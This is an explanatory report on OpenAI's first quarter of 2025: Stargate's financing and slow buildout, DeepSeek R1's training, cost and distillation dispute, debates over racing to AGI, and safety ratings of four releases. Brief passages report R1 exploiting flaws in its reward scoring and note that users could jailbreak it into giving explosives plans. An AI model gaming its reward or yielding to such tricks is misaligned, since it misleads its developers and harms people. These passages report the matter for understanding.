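# OpenAI, January to March 2025: Stargate, DeepSeek and the $40 Billion Round

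## OpenAI at the start of 2025, its Economic Blueprint and Stargate

OpenAI is an American artificial intelligence company, best known for the chatbot ChatGPT. In the first three months of 2025 it announced a $500 billion data-center venture at the White House, faced a capable, low-cost Chinese rival in DeepSeek, released four notable AI systems, turned down a takeover bid from Elon Musk and agreed to raise $40 billion. Its earlier structure and funding explain much of this.

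OpenAI began in 2015 as a charity whose founders included Musk and Sam Altman, now its chief executive. Its purpose was to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. The OpenAI charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Donations could not pay for the computing power, or compute, that large models need, so in 2019 OpenAI set up a company that could take investors' money, governed by the charity's board. The first investors could earn at most 100 times their investment, and anything above that would go to the charity. Microsoft became the main backer, committing about $13 billion by 2024. In return it got rights to OpenAI's technology and became its exclusive cloud provider.

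In October 2024 investors put another $6.6 billion into OpenAI, at a valuation of $157 billion including the new money. In late December OpenAI published a plan to turn the capped-profit company into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' returns. The charity would own shares and fund work in health care, education and science, but the corporation would run the business.

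In September 2024 OpenAI released a preview of o1, its first reasoning model. A reasoning model is a language model trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error with rewards) to work through a problem in text before it answers. In December OpenAI previewed a successor, o3, which did far better on hard mathematics and programming tests. Reasoning models tend to do better the longer they work on a problem, so they need a lot of compute in daily use as well as in training.

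### The Economic Blueprint

On January 13, 2025, a week before Donald Trump returned to the White House, OpenAI published its proposals for American AI policy, called the Economic Blueprint. In a summary released that day, OpenAI (2025) named chips, data, energy and talent as the keys to winning on AI, and described a race with China that America "can and must win". It said an estimated $175 billion in global funds was waiting to be invested in AI projects, and that if the US did not attract the money, it would go to China-backed projects and strengthen the Chinese Communist Party's influence.

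OpenAI did not show how it reached the figure or explain why money not invested in the US would have to go to China rather than to Europe, Japan or the Gulf.

The full document, OpenAI's *AI in America* (2025), which OpenAI revised in February to add proposals on workforce training, has a long list of requests on infrastructure. Among them:

- zones where federal, state and local governments speed up permits for new solar arrays, wind farms and nuclear reactors
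- much higher federal spending on power and data lines
- federal promises to buy output, and federal credit support, for large AI projects
- a compact with allies on capital and supply chains, with some common security standards
- freedom for AI models to learn from publicly available information

OpenAI justified the credit support by saying that private markets alone may not be able to pay for all the infrastructure. That seems at odds with the $175 billion waiting to be invested, though both could be true if the need is large enough.

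OpenAI wanted the federal government to replace what it called a patchwork of state laws. It proposed a voluntary pathway on which developers of large language models would work with federal agencies to define evaluations, test models and exchange information. In return, federal preemption would exempt those developers from state rules on the risks the agencies handle, whether or not the states agreed. OpenAI did not specify what would happen if a model did badly in the federal tests.

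OpenAI drew its case for light rules from the history of the car. Britain's Red Flag Act of 1865 required a person to walk ahead of each vehicle with a flag, and the British industry fell behind, while American officials built roads and removed obstacles. OpenAI's account left out 1966, when Congress, after decades of road deaths, gave the federal government power to set binding safety standards for cars.

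The security proposals are more concrete. OpenAI asked the government to share threat briefings and high-level test results with American developers, give them access to classified computing clusters for risk evaluations, and help protect their models from theft. It also wanted frontier models exported to allies, with limits on exports to adversaries. To protect children, the Economic Blueprint proposes keeping abuse material out of AI development and working with law enforcement. It also proposes labeling AI-made images, audio and video with their origin.

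The Blueprint contains safety policy, but the catastrophic risks it covers all come from criminals, terrorists and hostile states misusing or stealing a model. It does not discuss a model acting in ways its developers never intended. It also does not mention AGI, and its foreword gives OpenAI's mission as ensuring that "artificial intelligence benefits everyone", without the word "general". OpenAI did not propose mandatory testing before release, outside audits, a duty to report incidents or any condition under which a developer should hold a model back. For its own conduct, it pointed to its Preparedness Framework, the company policy for rating catastrophic risks and deciding which models it may release.

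OpenAI used the same paper to ask for relief from state safety rules, which makes it less persuasive to argue that an economic paper need not cover all this. OpenAI repeated the request in a March submission to the White House, by which time the Chinese company DeepSeek had strengthened the race argument.

### Stargate's terms

On January 21, eight days after the Blueprint, Altman announced the Stargate Project at the White House with Trump, Masayoshi Son of the Japanese investment group SoftBank and Larry Ellison of the software and cloud company Oracle. According to OpenAI's *Announcing The Stargate Project* (2025), this was a new company that "intends to invest" $500 billion over four years in AI infrastructure for OpenAI in the United States. It would begin deploying $100 billion "immediately".

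The four initial equity funders were SoftBank, OpenAI, Oracle and MGX, an investment fund from Abu Dhabi. OpenAI and SoftBank did not publish how much each would put in. SoftBank was responsible for finances and OpenAI for operations, with Son as chairman. The technology partners were the chip designer Arm, Microsoft, the chipmaker Nvidia, Oracle and OpenAI. The partners were still finalizing definitive agreements. SoftBank's copy of the announcement, *Announcing The Stargate Project* (2025), includes the standard warning that actual results may differ from forward-looking statements.

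This required Microsoft to give up its exclusivity on OpenAI's new computing capacity. Microsoft (2025) announced the same day that it would instead have a right of first refusal, so OpenAI could go elsewhere but Microsoft had the first chance to supply. Microsoft also approved OpenAI's plans to build additional capacity, mainly for research and training. The other main terms stayed in place through 2030, including Microsoft's use of OpenAI's models in its own products, revenue sharing in both directions, and the rule that OpenAI's interface for outside developers runs only on Azure, Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft gave up the right of first refusal nine months later, in October 2025, when OpenAI contracted to buy another $250 billion of Azure services.

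Parts of Stargate predated the January ceremony. The announcement described construction as "currently underway, starting in Texas". *OpenAI Stargate Abilene*, a record the research group Epoch AI compiles from satellite images, permits and company statements, dates the first land clearing at that site, in Abilene, to May 2024. OpenAI and Microsoft had also discussed a $100 billion, 5-gigawatt data center, but the talks fell through in 2024, according to a feature republished by BeBeez. Some of the money had already been announced too. Son had promised $100 billion of American AI investment beside Trump in December, and Stargate was expected to draw on that pledge, according to Bloomberg's *Musk, Altman Spar Over $100B AI Venture Hyped by Trump* (2025). The new elements in January were the joint company, SoftBank's lead on financing, Microsoft's concession and the $500 billion figure.

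The US government put in no money under the announced terms, though one backer, MGX, is backed by a foreign state. Trump offered support, and The Washington Times (2025) quoted him as saying, "We want it to be in this country and we're making it available." Data Center Dynamics reported that the investors' representatives called the project possible only because of Trump. Bloomberg, however, noted that in his first term Trump had repeatedly promoted corporate spending promises that never came true or that companies had made earlier and repackaged.

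### The dispute over the money

Musk had left OpenAI in 2018. By January 2025 he ran a competitor, xAI, was suing OpenAI, and led the new administration's cost-cutting office. Hours after the announcement he wrote on X that the investors "don't actually have the money", then added, "SoftBank has well under $10B secured. I have that on good authority." Altman replied "Wrong, as you surely know" and, as Fortune (2025) reported, invited Musk to visit the first site. He also suggested that Musk disliked the venture because it could rival his own AI work. When Fox News asked the White House press secretary, Karoline Leavitt, about Musk's claim, she said Americans should take the word of Trump and the chief executives.

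Musk named no source for his $10 billion figure, and nothing public has confirmed it. His broader charge had some basis. SoftBank held about $25 billion in cash and equivalents at the end of September 2024, Bloomberg reported, a quarter of what the partners said they would start deploying immediately. But it also owned about 90% of Arm, then worth around $160 billion. Bloomberg had earlier reported a plan to turn tens of billions of dollars into hundreds through project finance, in which lenders rely mainly on the project's income for repayment. This is a common way to fund infrastructure, but SoftBank still had to find the lenders.

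Visiting the Abilene site, as Altman invited Musk to do, would not have shown whether SoftBank had the money. The site existed, but the company Crusoe was building it, and the chips now there belong to Oracle.

The joint company struggled over the next eighteen months. In July 2025, *SoftBank-OpenAI's $500-bn AI project struggles to take off* (Brown and Jin, 2025) reported that the company had not completed a single data-center deal and that SoftBank and OpenAI disagreed on crucial terms, including where to build. *Stargate at the starting gate* (Oreskovic, 2025) described the reduced goal as one small data center by the end of the year, probably in Ohio, and reported the partners' reply that they were advancing projects in several states at "hyperscale and speed".

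The Decoder's *Stargate's $500 billion AI infrastructure project reportedly stalls over unresolved disputes* relayed a report by The Information that the joint company still had no staff and was not developing any data centers more than a year after the White House event. OpenAI had meanwhile tried to build its own data centers, but lenders refused to back projects of that size from a company with heavy losses and an unproven business model. OpenAI then went back to Oracle and SoftBank and made a separate deal with each. The account rests on three unnamed sources, and OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank declined to comment, but it fits the contracts that the companies announced.

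The largest of these was the Oracle agreement of July 2025, for up to 4.5 gigawatts of capacity. In September, SoftBank (2025) valued the agreement at more than $300 billion over five years and announced five new sites with OpenAI and Oracle. According to The Information, Oracle and OpenAI share any cost overruns and savings. The name "Stargate" now covered all of this, and in April 2026 Bloomberg's *OpenAI Meets Key AI Computing Capacity Goal Ahead of Schedule* (2026) described it as a catchall brand for OpenAI's data-center plans.

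Musk was therefore roughly right about the company the four funders announced. It did not have the money, and as far as is publicly known, it never built the data centers. If he meant that the data centers would not be built at all, he was wrong, because OpenAI found others to pay for them.

### Progress to late 2026

OpenAI says that it is ahead of schedule, but it measures its progress against a 10-gigawatt target that is not in the written announcement of January 2025. By July 2025 OpenAI was describing its White House commitment as $500 billion "into 10 gigawatts of AI infrastructure", in a statement quoted by the American Public Power Association. In September the partners aimed to secure the whole amount by the end of that year. They fell short of the capacity they wanted through SoftBank and Oracle, The Information reported, and OpenAI also turned to Amazon, Google and the chip companies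 AMD and Cerebras. OpenAI's *Building the compute infrastructure for the Intelligence Age* (April 2026) restates the commitment as "securing" 10 gigawatts by 2029 and says that OpenAI has already passed it. Bloomberg explained that this meant OpenAI had signed contracts for the capacity.

Working capacity is much smaller. Epoch AI estimates that Abilene had 824 megawatts of IT power as of November 2026, at a capital cost of $31.2 billion. IT power is what the computing equipment can draw; cooling and other overhead add 20 to 50%. Oracle confirmed six of the eight buildings, or 618 megawatts, on an earnings call in September, and Epoch inferred the last two from the pace of earlier construction. The estimate calls for some caution because Epoch has overestimated Abilene's capacity before. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026) first put the site at 0.6 gigawatts of total power in April, and Epoch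 halved that figure after Oracle stated that 200 megawatts were operational.

Even so, Abilene ranks third in the world by IT power and second by computing capacity in Epoch AI's directory, and OpenAI trained its GPT-5.5 model there. Epoch tracks the other OpenAI Stargate sites in separate records, including those for Shackelford, Milam, Wisconsin, New Mexico and the UAE.

| Site | Planned capacity | Estimated capital cost | State | Record |
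|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abilene, Texas | 824 MW (IT) | $31.2 billion | Running | Epoch AI, November 2026 |
| Shackelford County, Texas | 1,400 MW (IT) | $53.0 billion | Nothing online | Epoch AI, July 2026 |
| Milam County, Texas | 857 MW (IT) | $32.5 billion | Nothing online | Epoch AI, July 2026 |
| Port Washington, Wisconsin | 902 MW (IT) | $34.2 billion | Under construction, due late 2028 | Epoch AI, May 2026 |
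| Doña Ana County, New Mexico | 2.2 GW (total) | no figure | Foundation work, due late 2028 | Epoch AI, April 2026 |
| Saline Township, Michigan | 1.4 GW (total) | no figure | Foundation work, due late 2028 | Epoch AI, April 2026 |
| Lordstown, Ohio | under 0.3 GW (total) | no figure | Some land cleared, no date | Epoch AI, April 2026 |
| Abu Dhabi, UAE | 1,000 MW (IT) | $37.9 billion | Under construction, due early 2028 | Epoch AI, November 2026 |

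Nearly halfway through the four years, about a tenth of the planned 10 gigawatts is running. Epoch estimates that the capacity working at Abilene at the end of 2025 had cost $7.8 billion. That figure excludes developers' spending on unfinished sites, but it still seems unlikely that $100 billion was spent "immediately". The spending and capacity targets also don't match very well, since at Epoch's estimated cost of about $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power, 10 gigawatts would cost about $380 billion.

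Power supply accounts for many of the delays. The developers chose on-site gas plants for several campuses to avoid the long wait for grid connections, but Cleanview's *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More* argues that this backfired. Crusoe's chief executive put the cost of its data centers at $19.2 billion per gigawatt, including the gas plants but not the chips, compared with a typical $9–11 billion. A competitor's grid-powered site passed one gigawatt in March 2026, when Stargate had a fifth of that.

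The Shackelford campus did not get a permit for enough gas power until November 19, 2026, after a two-month pause in Texas approvals. Thomas (2026) notes in Cleanview's newsletter that the earlier permit covered less than half of what the campus needs. In New Mexico, gas supply problems could cause a delay of a year or two, according to an analysis by the research firm SemiAnalysis, which the Russian trade site ServerNews summarized in *Четыре плана «Б» и все провальные* (2026).

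Some plans have shrunk or met local resistance. OpenAI dropped an expansion of Abilene to 2.1 gigawatts, and Microsoft took the adjoining site. Lordstown has banned further data centers. ServerNews' *Stargate* (2026) summarizes a July 2026 review by the trade publication Data Center Knowledge, which reported that the British and Norwegian projects had faltered and that bad weather had already interrupted operations at Abilene. The review also cites analysts at Synergy Research Group, who were less worried. They argued that large cloud companies now routinely build gigawatt campuses and that the harder problem is finding investors who can wait for their money.

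### The Ohio lease

OpenAI made its biggest commitment so far in August 2026, when it took a 20-year lease on a campus at a former uranium plant in Pike County, Ohio. SB Energy, a SoftBank company, will build, own and operate the site. The lease covers about 8 gigawatts of IT capacity, according to OpenAI (2026). The 10 gigawatts reported in Deutscher (2026), *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank's SB Energy*, is the new energy supply. The first 800 megawatts should arrive in 2028 and construction will run through 2032, so most of the campus falls outside the four years of the original pledge.

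OpenAI will pay only as finished capacity becomes available, using revenue and money from investors. Until then, Nvidia carries much of the risk. It will invest $1.5 billion in SB Energy and back the credit for the land, power and buildings of the first 4.25 gigawatts. If OpenAI abandons the lease and no other tenant replaces it, Nvidia has reportedly agreed to cover SB Energy's losses, up to $105 billion. The site will use Nvidia chips exclusively. OpenAI has also invested $500 million in SB Energy, so Nvidia is guaranteeing its own customer's rent to a landlord in which both companies invest. This may work well while demand for AI grows, but if OpenAI's revenue disappoints, Nvidia could lose a major customer and owe billions on the guarantee at the same time.

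OpenAI had asked Washington for this kind of credit support in the Blueprint. Here a chipmaker supplies it, and the federal government contributes part of the land, which the Department of Energy controls. In July, SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia could reportedly backstop $250B loan for new OpenAI data center campus* (2026) relayed reports that the Ohio site alone could cost over $500 billion including its chips, a sum on the scale of the original announcement. The site needs new power plants and transmission lines to expand beyond its first 800 megawatts, and OpenAI says development still depends on permits, environmental reviews and financing, among other things.

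## DeepSeek R1 and the argument over racing

Stargate rested on the belief that better AI would need far more computing power. On January 20, 2025, the day before the White House ceremony, the Chinese company DeepSeek, based in Hangzhou, released R1, a reasoning model that seemed to cast doubt on this belief. DeepSeek (2025) described R1's performance as "on par with OpenAI-o1". R1 is open-weight, meaning that DeepSeek published the trained parameters and anyone can run or modify the model. The license also lets others sell products built on R1 and train their own models on its outputs.

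### How DeepSeek trained R1

DeepSeek started from V3-Base, a language model it had trained on 14.8 trillion tokens (word fragments). V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for each token, which keeps its running costs down. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a first experiment, R1-Zero, in which DeepSeek applied reinforcement learning to V3-Base without first training it on worked solutions.

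For each question, the model wrote 16 answers. A program checked math results against the known solution and ran code against test cases. It also rewarded answers for following the required format. Each answer's score was its reward minus the average of the 16 rewards, divided by the standard deviation of those rewards. Suppose four of the 16 answers are right and earn 1, and the rest earn 0. The average is 0.25, so each right answer scores about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training then makes answers like the right ones more likely, while limiting how much each step can change the model.

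If all 16 answers are wrong, the model has nothing to learn from, so the base model, V3, must already succeed some of the time. Epoch AI therefore considered V3 the hard part. Over 10,400 training steps, R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition for high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its answers grew longer, and it checked and revised its work more often.

R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and mixed English with Chinese. To turn it into a usable product, DeepSeek took four more steps:

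1. It collected thousands of R1-Zero's correct solutions, had V3 rewrite them in a readable style and human annotators check them, and fine-tuned V3-Base on the result.
2. It ran reinforcement learning again, with an extra reward for keeping to one language.
3. It used the new model to generate solutions and kept about 600,000 correct ones. It added 200,000 examples of other work, such as writing and translation, and fine-tuned on the whole set.
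4. It ran a last round of reinforcement learning, in which separate models also scored answers for helpfulness and harmlessness.

DeepSeek used those separate models only in the last 400 of 1,700 steps. In longer runs R1 learned to exploit flaws in the scoring, and its helpfulness scores rose while its results on programming contests fell.

| Test | o1 | R1 |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition math) | 79.2% | 79.8% |
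| MATH-500 (math problems) | 96.4% | 97.3% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 75.7% | 71.5% |
| Codeforces (programming contests, rating) | 2061 | 2029 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software) | 48.9% | 49.2% |
| Aider (code editing) | 61.7% | 53.3% |
| SimpleQA (obscure facts) | 47.0% | 30.1% |

Guo and colleagues took o1's scores from OpenAI's reports because they had trouble accessing o1 from China. R1 matched o1 on mathematics but answered far fewer factual questions correctly. Epoch AI found that o1 scored higher on six of the 11 measures with scores for both models, though two of those six are results from the same Codeforces test expressed in different ways. Epoch expected o1 to be slightly better overall, since developers tend to publish comparisons that favor their own models.

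The price difference was much larger. DeepSeek charged $2.19 per million output tokens, and OpenAI's *o1* page lists $60, about 27 times as much. Epoch attributed most of this difference to OpenAI's profit margins, since DeepSeek seemed to be selling close to cost.

### The $5.6 million figure

The $5.576 million figure that made DeepSeek famous is an estimate of the cost of training V3, and it comes from the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), published a month before R1. DeepSeek counted 2.664 million GPU-hours (one chip working for one hour) for the main training run, 119,000 for extending the model to longer texts and 5,000 for the final tuning. It then multiplied the total, 2.788 million GPU-hours, by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour.

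The rental figure covers one successful run. DeepSeek noted that the figure excludes earlier research and trial experiments. It also excludes salaries and overheads, and buying the cluster's 2,048 Nvidia chips would have cost far more than it suggests. Estimates for the whole V3 project range from tens of millions to several hundred million dollars, according to The Decoder's *Deepseek says training its R1 model cost just $294,000*.

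The figure also excludes the R1 training stage. DeepSeek gave no cost for that stage in January, as CTV News noted. It first published one in September 2025, when *Nature* published a peer-reviewed version of the paper. The stage took 147,000 GPU-hours, or $294,000 at the same rental price, and more than two thirds of that was for R1-Zero. Adding this to the earlier figure gives a total of about $5.9 million.

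Some people suspected DeepSeek of hiding its real costs. Epoch AI checked the V3 figure against the size of the model and its training data, and found that the chips would have needed to run at only about 23% of their maximum speed. Epoch thought the cost was, if anything, high for a model of this design. The figure seems accurate, but many people made the mistake of comparing the rental cost of one run with a lab's yearly budget, or even with the $500 billion planned for Stargate.

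### The market fall and Altman's reply

DeepSeek's app reached the top of Apple's free chart in the US over the weekend of January 25. On Monday, January 27, Nvidia's shares fell 17%, and the company lost almost $600 billion in market value. NBC DFW's *Nvidia sheds almost $600 billion in market cap* called this the biggest one-day loss for any American company. Fortune (2025) reported that shares of the chipmaker Broadcom fell over 19% and that the US-listed shares of TSMC, which manufactures Nvidia's chips, fell more than 15%.

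Investors feared that if good models could be trained so cheaply, AI companies would need fewer advanced chips. But when models get cheaper, people may also use them much more. OpenAI's later data-center contracts suggest that this effect has been larger so far.

Altman responded that evening in a post on X, quoted in The Hill's *OpenAI's Sam Altman calls DeepSeek model 'impressive'*. He praised what DeepSeek could deliver for the price and said it was "legit invigorating to have a new competitor". He also promised much better models and added, "we will pull up some releases." OpenAI released its small reasoning model o3-mini four days later, though Altman had said before R1 came out that it was about two weeks away.

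### The distillation allegation

OpenAI's tone changed within two days. On January 28, David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, told Fox News there was "substantial evidence" that DeepSeek had distilled knowledge from OpenAI's models. Distillation means training one model on another's outputs so that it gains some of the same abilities. The technique is common and often legitimate, but OpenAI's terms of use forbid using it to build competing products.

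OpenAI's own statement the next day was weaker. *OpenAI says DeepSeek may have "inappropriately" used its models' output* (Axios) quotes a spokesperson saying the company was "reviewing indications" that DeepSeek may have done this. *DeepSeek used OpenAI's model to train its competitor using 'distillation'* (Nolan, 2025) reports that OpenAI declined to give details of its evidence when asked. Nolan also pointed out that OpenAI would find the charge hard to prove without seeing DeepSeek's internal data.

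DeepSeek answered in the peer-reviewed version of its paper, where Guo and colleagues wrote that they had trained V3-Base on ordinary web pages and e-books, some of which contained "a significant number of OpenAI-model-generated answers". They said they had not deliberately added OpenAI's outputs in the last phase of training. According to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, they also told the journal's referees that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models. One referee, Lewis Tunstall of the AI platform Hugging Face, could not be completely sure of this, but thought other labs' replications showed that DeepSeek's method probably works without such copying.

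The denial about reasoning examples seems right. OpenAI hid o1's full reasoning from users, so DeepSeek could not simply have copied it, and R1-Zero reached 77.9% on AIME before DeepSeek added any worked solutions. But the denial does not rule out the use of OpenAI's outputs for other tasks, and DeepSeek has not published its training data.

OpenAI has disclosed more since then, mostly about later conduct. In a February 2026 memo to a House committee, it accused DeepSeek of "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on American labs and reported "new, obfuscated methods" of getting around its defenses, according to a Bloomberg story in the Taipei Times (2026). OpenAI also linked some of the accounts involved to DeepSeek employees, according to a Reuters report in The News. Later that month, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese labs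 of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. In April, the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused Chinese and other foreign actors of industrial-scale distillation, ASIS International reported.

This makes it more plausible that DeepSeek distilled OpenAI's models in 2024 too, but it isn't direct evidence about R1. In testimony to Congress that April, Yusuf Mahmood of the America First Policy Institute stated as fact that DeepSeek had built R1 through a distillation attack, and cited a DeepSeek paper on its use of external data. If he meant the passage about web pages, it does not show that DeepSeek built R1 this way.

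Many people found the complaint hypocritical. OpenAI had trained its models on other people's work without permission, and The New York Times and other publishers were suing it for copyright infringement. The two cases differ legally because OpenAI's complaint rests on a contract that its users accept, and the publishers had made no agreement with OpenAI. It's hard to see why that makes OpenAI's position more sympathetic. DeepSeek allows anyone to distill R1.

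### Open models and the March submission

On January 31, Altman said in a Reddit Q&A that he personally thought OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" about open source and needed a different strategy. He added that not all his colleagues agreed and that it was not the top priority. In August 2025, OpenAI released two open-weight language models, its first since GPT-2 in 2019.

OpenAI officially responded to DeepSeek on March 13 in a submission to the White House, which was preparing an AI Action Plan. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, signed it. Lehane (2025) conceded that R1 was "at best on par with several US models" but argued that it showed the American lead was narrow and shrinking. He made three requests that drew on this argument.

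The first renewed the Blueprint's request to exempt cooperating companies from state safety rules, as part of wider protection from liability. Lehane cited SB 1047, a California safety bill that the governor had vetoed six months earlier, as an example of such rules. He argued that states could enforce their laws more easily against American companies than Chinese ones, which would give China an advantage.

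He asked the government to protect AI companies' ability to train on copyrighted material as fair use, and to weigh in on lawsuits where necessary. He wrote that "the race for AI is effectively over" if Chinese developers have free access to data and American companies do not.

Lehane also wanted restrictions on Chinese AI. He called DeepSeek "state-subsidized" and "state-controlled", without citing evidence for either, and compared it to Huawei, the telecoms company that the US treats as a security threat. Under his proposal, the countries with the freest access to American chips might have to ban Chinese equipment, along with Chinese models that violate users' privacy or create security risks. His privacy argument applies to DeepSeek's app, which sends data to China, but not to copies of R1 that people run on their own servers. A hidden flaw in the model could still harm those people.

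OpenAI (2025) presented all this as building on the January Blueprint, with only the copyright proposals updated. The proposals overlap heavily, but the emphasis changed in two months. Learning from public information had been one item on a long list in January and became a matter of national security in March. The Blueprint did not mention AGI, while Lehane wrote that the American industry was approaching it. The Blueprint's measures on child safety and labeling AI-made media disappeared. OpenAI still proposed no mandatory testing and did not discuss models acting against their developers' intentions, which one might expect to matter more if AGI is close.

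### The case against racing

On the day Nvidia's shares fell, Steven Adler announced on X that he had left OpenAI in November after four years of safety work there. He called the race to AGI "a very risky gamble, with huge downside". He argued that no lab knows how to align an AGI, that is, to make it reliably act as its developers intend, and that a lab that takes the time to find out may fall behind others that cut corners. In his view, this pressures even a lab that wants to be responsible to speed up, and the faster everyone goes, the less likely it is that anyone finds a solution in time.

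Adler called this a bad equilibrium, a situation in which nobody gains by changing course alone, though everyone would be better off changing together. Whether AI labs are really in one depends on what they believe. A lab that thinks a misaligned AGI would be a disaster for everyone, including its builder, has little to gain from winning the race and a selfish reason to slow down. The pressure to hurry is greatest for a lab that thinks the danger is modest or trusts itself much more than its rivals. Most leading labs seem to hold at least one of these views.

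Events that week fit the argument fairly well. Altman's first public reaction to a strong competitor was to promise earlier releases, although a promise on X does not show that OpenAI cut any tests. DeepSeek is a clearer case. The revised paper was the first version in which Guo and colleagues rated R1's built-in safety as "moderate" and warned that users could trick it into giving workable plans for making explosives, or remove its protections by fine-tuning. Scientific American reports that DeepSeek added detail on safety in response to the referees. By then people had been downloading the weights for eight months.

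The first International AI Safety Report, written by 96 experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, came out on January 29. It warned that competitive pressure may lead companies to invest less in managing risks. It also reported that experts disagree widely about how likely humans are to lose control of advanced AI, so Adler's fear is far from a consensus view. Bengio told The Guardian that DeepSeek's progress meant a closer race, which is usually bad for safety because a company that feels well ahead can be more careful.

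Governments could make labs in such a race slow down together, but the AI summit in Paris on February 10 and 11 gave little reason to expect that they would. Vice President JD Vance told the summit that hand-wringing about safety would not win the AI future. About 60 countries, including China, signed the closing declaration, but the US and Britain refused. Britain said the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not do enough on national security. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the summit a missed opportunity.

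### The case for keeping a lead

Amodei nevertheless wanted the US to stay ahead. In his essay *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (January 2025), he argued that V3 was roughly in line with the steady fall in training costs, and that it came close to American models seven to ten months older. He wrote that labs spend such savings on training smarter models, so chips would matter as much as before. He expected that building AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything would take millions of chips and probably happen in 2026 or 2027. If export controls kept China from getting those chips, democracies could take a lead, perhaps a lasting one, since AI systems would help build their successors. If not, China could match the US and direct more of its AI toward military uses.

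OpenAI argued more broadly that the alternative to American AI is authoritarian AI built by the Chinese Communist Party. Lehane wrote that the party was determined to overtake the US by 2030. The Chinese government set the same date in a 2017 plan to lead the world in AI generally, which is different from racing to build AGI.

The argument for keeping an American lead is strongest as a reply to the proposal that American labs slow down on their own. R1 showed that a Chinese company could get close with fewer and weaker chips, and voluntary restraint by an American lab does not bind DeepSeek. People who worry about surveillance or military use have good reason to care who is ahead.

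It is much weaker as an answer to Adler. If nobody can align an AGI, it matters less whether a democracy built it. A lead also makes the world safer only if the leader gives up some of it for safety, and OpenAI did not say when it would. Bengio thought a wide lead would allow more caution, while Lehane used a narrow lead to argue for fewer rules. It's not clear how wide the lead would have to be before OpenAI accepted stricter rules.

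How a country tries to stay ahead also matters. Export controls slow the follower without requiring anyone in the US to hurry, so someone who agrees with Adler could support them. Exemptions from state safety rules instead remove checks on the leader. Distillation makes speed even less useful, because if Chinese labs learn from American models as much as OpenAI alleges, each new American release helps them catch up. FDD's *OpenAI Alleges China's DeepSeek Stole its Intellectual Property* (2026), from a hawkish Washington think tank, describes distillation as a way around the chip controls. On that view, better defenses against distillation would protect the lead more safely than faster releases.

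### The race in late 2026

Epoch AI estimated in January 2025 that DeepSeek was about six months behind the leading American labs. Nearly two years later, the gap looks much the same. The best open-weight models are still Chinese and still some months behind. In early December 2026, the top open-weight model on the testing firm Artificial Analysis's index was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese lab Moonshot, according to Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026). American labs have kept their lead, but a long pause would use it up.

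In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment. He said that no incident had prompted the delay. So a leading lab can resist the pressure Adler described and slow down alone, at least briefly. But Anthropic is continuing its smaller-scale research, and its rivals are continuing to train their models. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated in December that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days.

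## Operator, o3-mini, deep research and GPT-4.5: the releases and their safety tests

OpenAI released four AI systems between January 23 and February 27, 2025, while it was asking the federal government for relief from state safety rules. No federal law required it to test them before release. OpenAI tested them under its own policy, the Preparedness Framework, and reported the results in system cards, which describe a model's safety tests and safeguards.

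### The rules for release

The first version of the Preparedness Framework dates from December 2023. It covered four categories of risk: cybersecurity, persuasion, CBRN (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats) and model autonomy, meaning a model's ability to escape its developer's systems, improve itself or acquire resources. OpenAI rated each model Low, Medium, High or Critical in each category. The framework allowed OpenAI to release a model only if it rated Medium or below with safeguards in place, and to develop a model further only if it rated High or below.

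OpenAI's staff ran tests whose score thresholds indicated a risk level, and an internal panel, the Safety Advisory Group, then decided the rating. The rating was therefore partly a judgment by people who worked for the company that wanted to release the model. Staff also tested research versions without the usual safety training, to see what someone might get out of a model after defeating its safeguards.

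### The four systems

Operator, released on January 23, used a web browser to do tasks for people, such as ordering groceries. The *Operator System Card* (2025) describes a version of GPT-4o, OpenAI's general-purpose model, that looks at screenshots and uses the cursor and keyboard. OpenAI first trained it on examples to read the screen and control the computer, then used reinforcement learning to teach it to reason and correct its errors.

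OpenAI released o3-mini, a small, fast reasoning model that was especially good at programming, on January 31. OpenAI trained it with reinforcement learning, like o1, and also taught it to reason about OpenAI's safety rules (OpenAI, 2025). The company had let outsiders attack a near-final version on January 4, before DeepSeek released R1, so DeepSeek can at most have hurried the last stage.

Deep research, released on February 2, searched the web and wrote long reports with citations. According to OpenAI's *Deep Research System Card* (2025), it ran on an early version of o3. OpenAI trained it by reinforcement learning on browsing tasks, and another model graded its work against known answers or a marking scheme.

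OpenAI released GPT-4.5 on February 27, describing it as its largest and most knowledgeable model (OpenAI, 2025). OpenAI scaled up pre-training, in which a model learns from a huge body of text, and then tuned the model with examples and human feedback. It was not a reasoning model. Two former employees told Kahn (2025) that OpenAI had originally intended it to be GPT-5. It cost 15 to 30 times as much to use as GPT-4o.

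| System | CBRN | Cybersecurity | Persuasion | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | Low | Low | Medium | Low |
| o3-mini | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Deep research | Medium | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| GPT-4.5 | Medium | Low | Medium | Low |

o3-mini was the first OpenAI model to rate Medium on autonomy, because it was better at coding and research engineering. It still did badly on tests of real machine-learning research, which a High rating required. Deep research was the first to rate Medium on cybersecurity. GPT-4.5 rated Low on both despite its size, which suggests that reasoning training was adding more to these risks than bigger models were.

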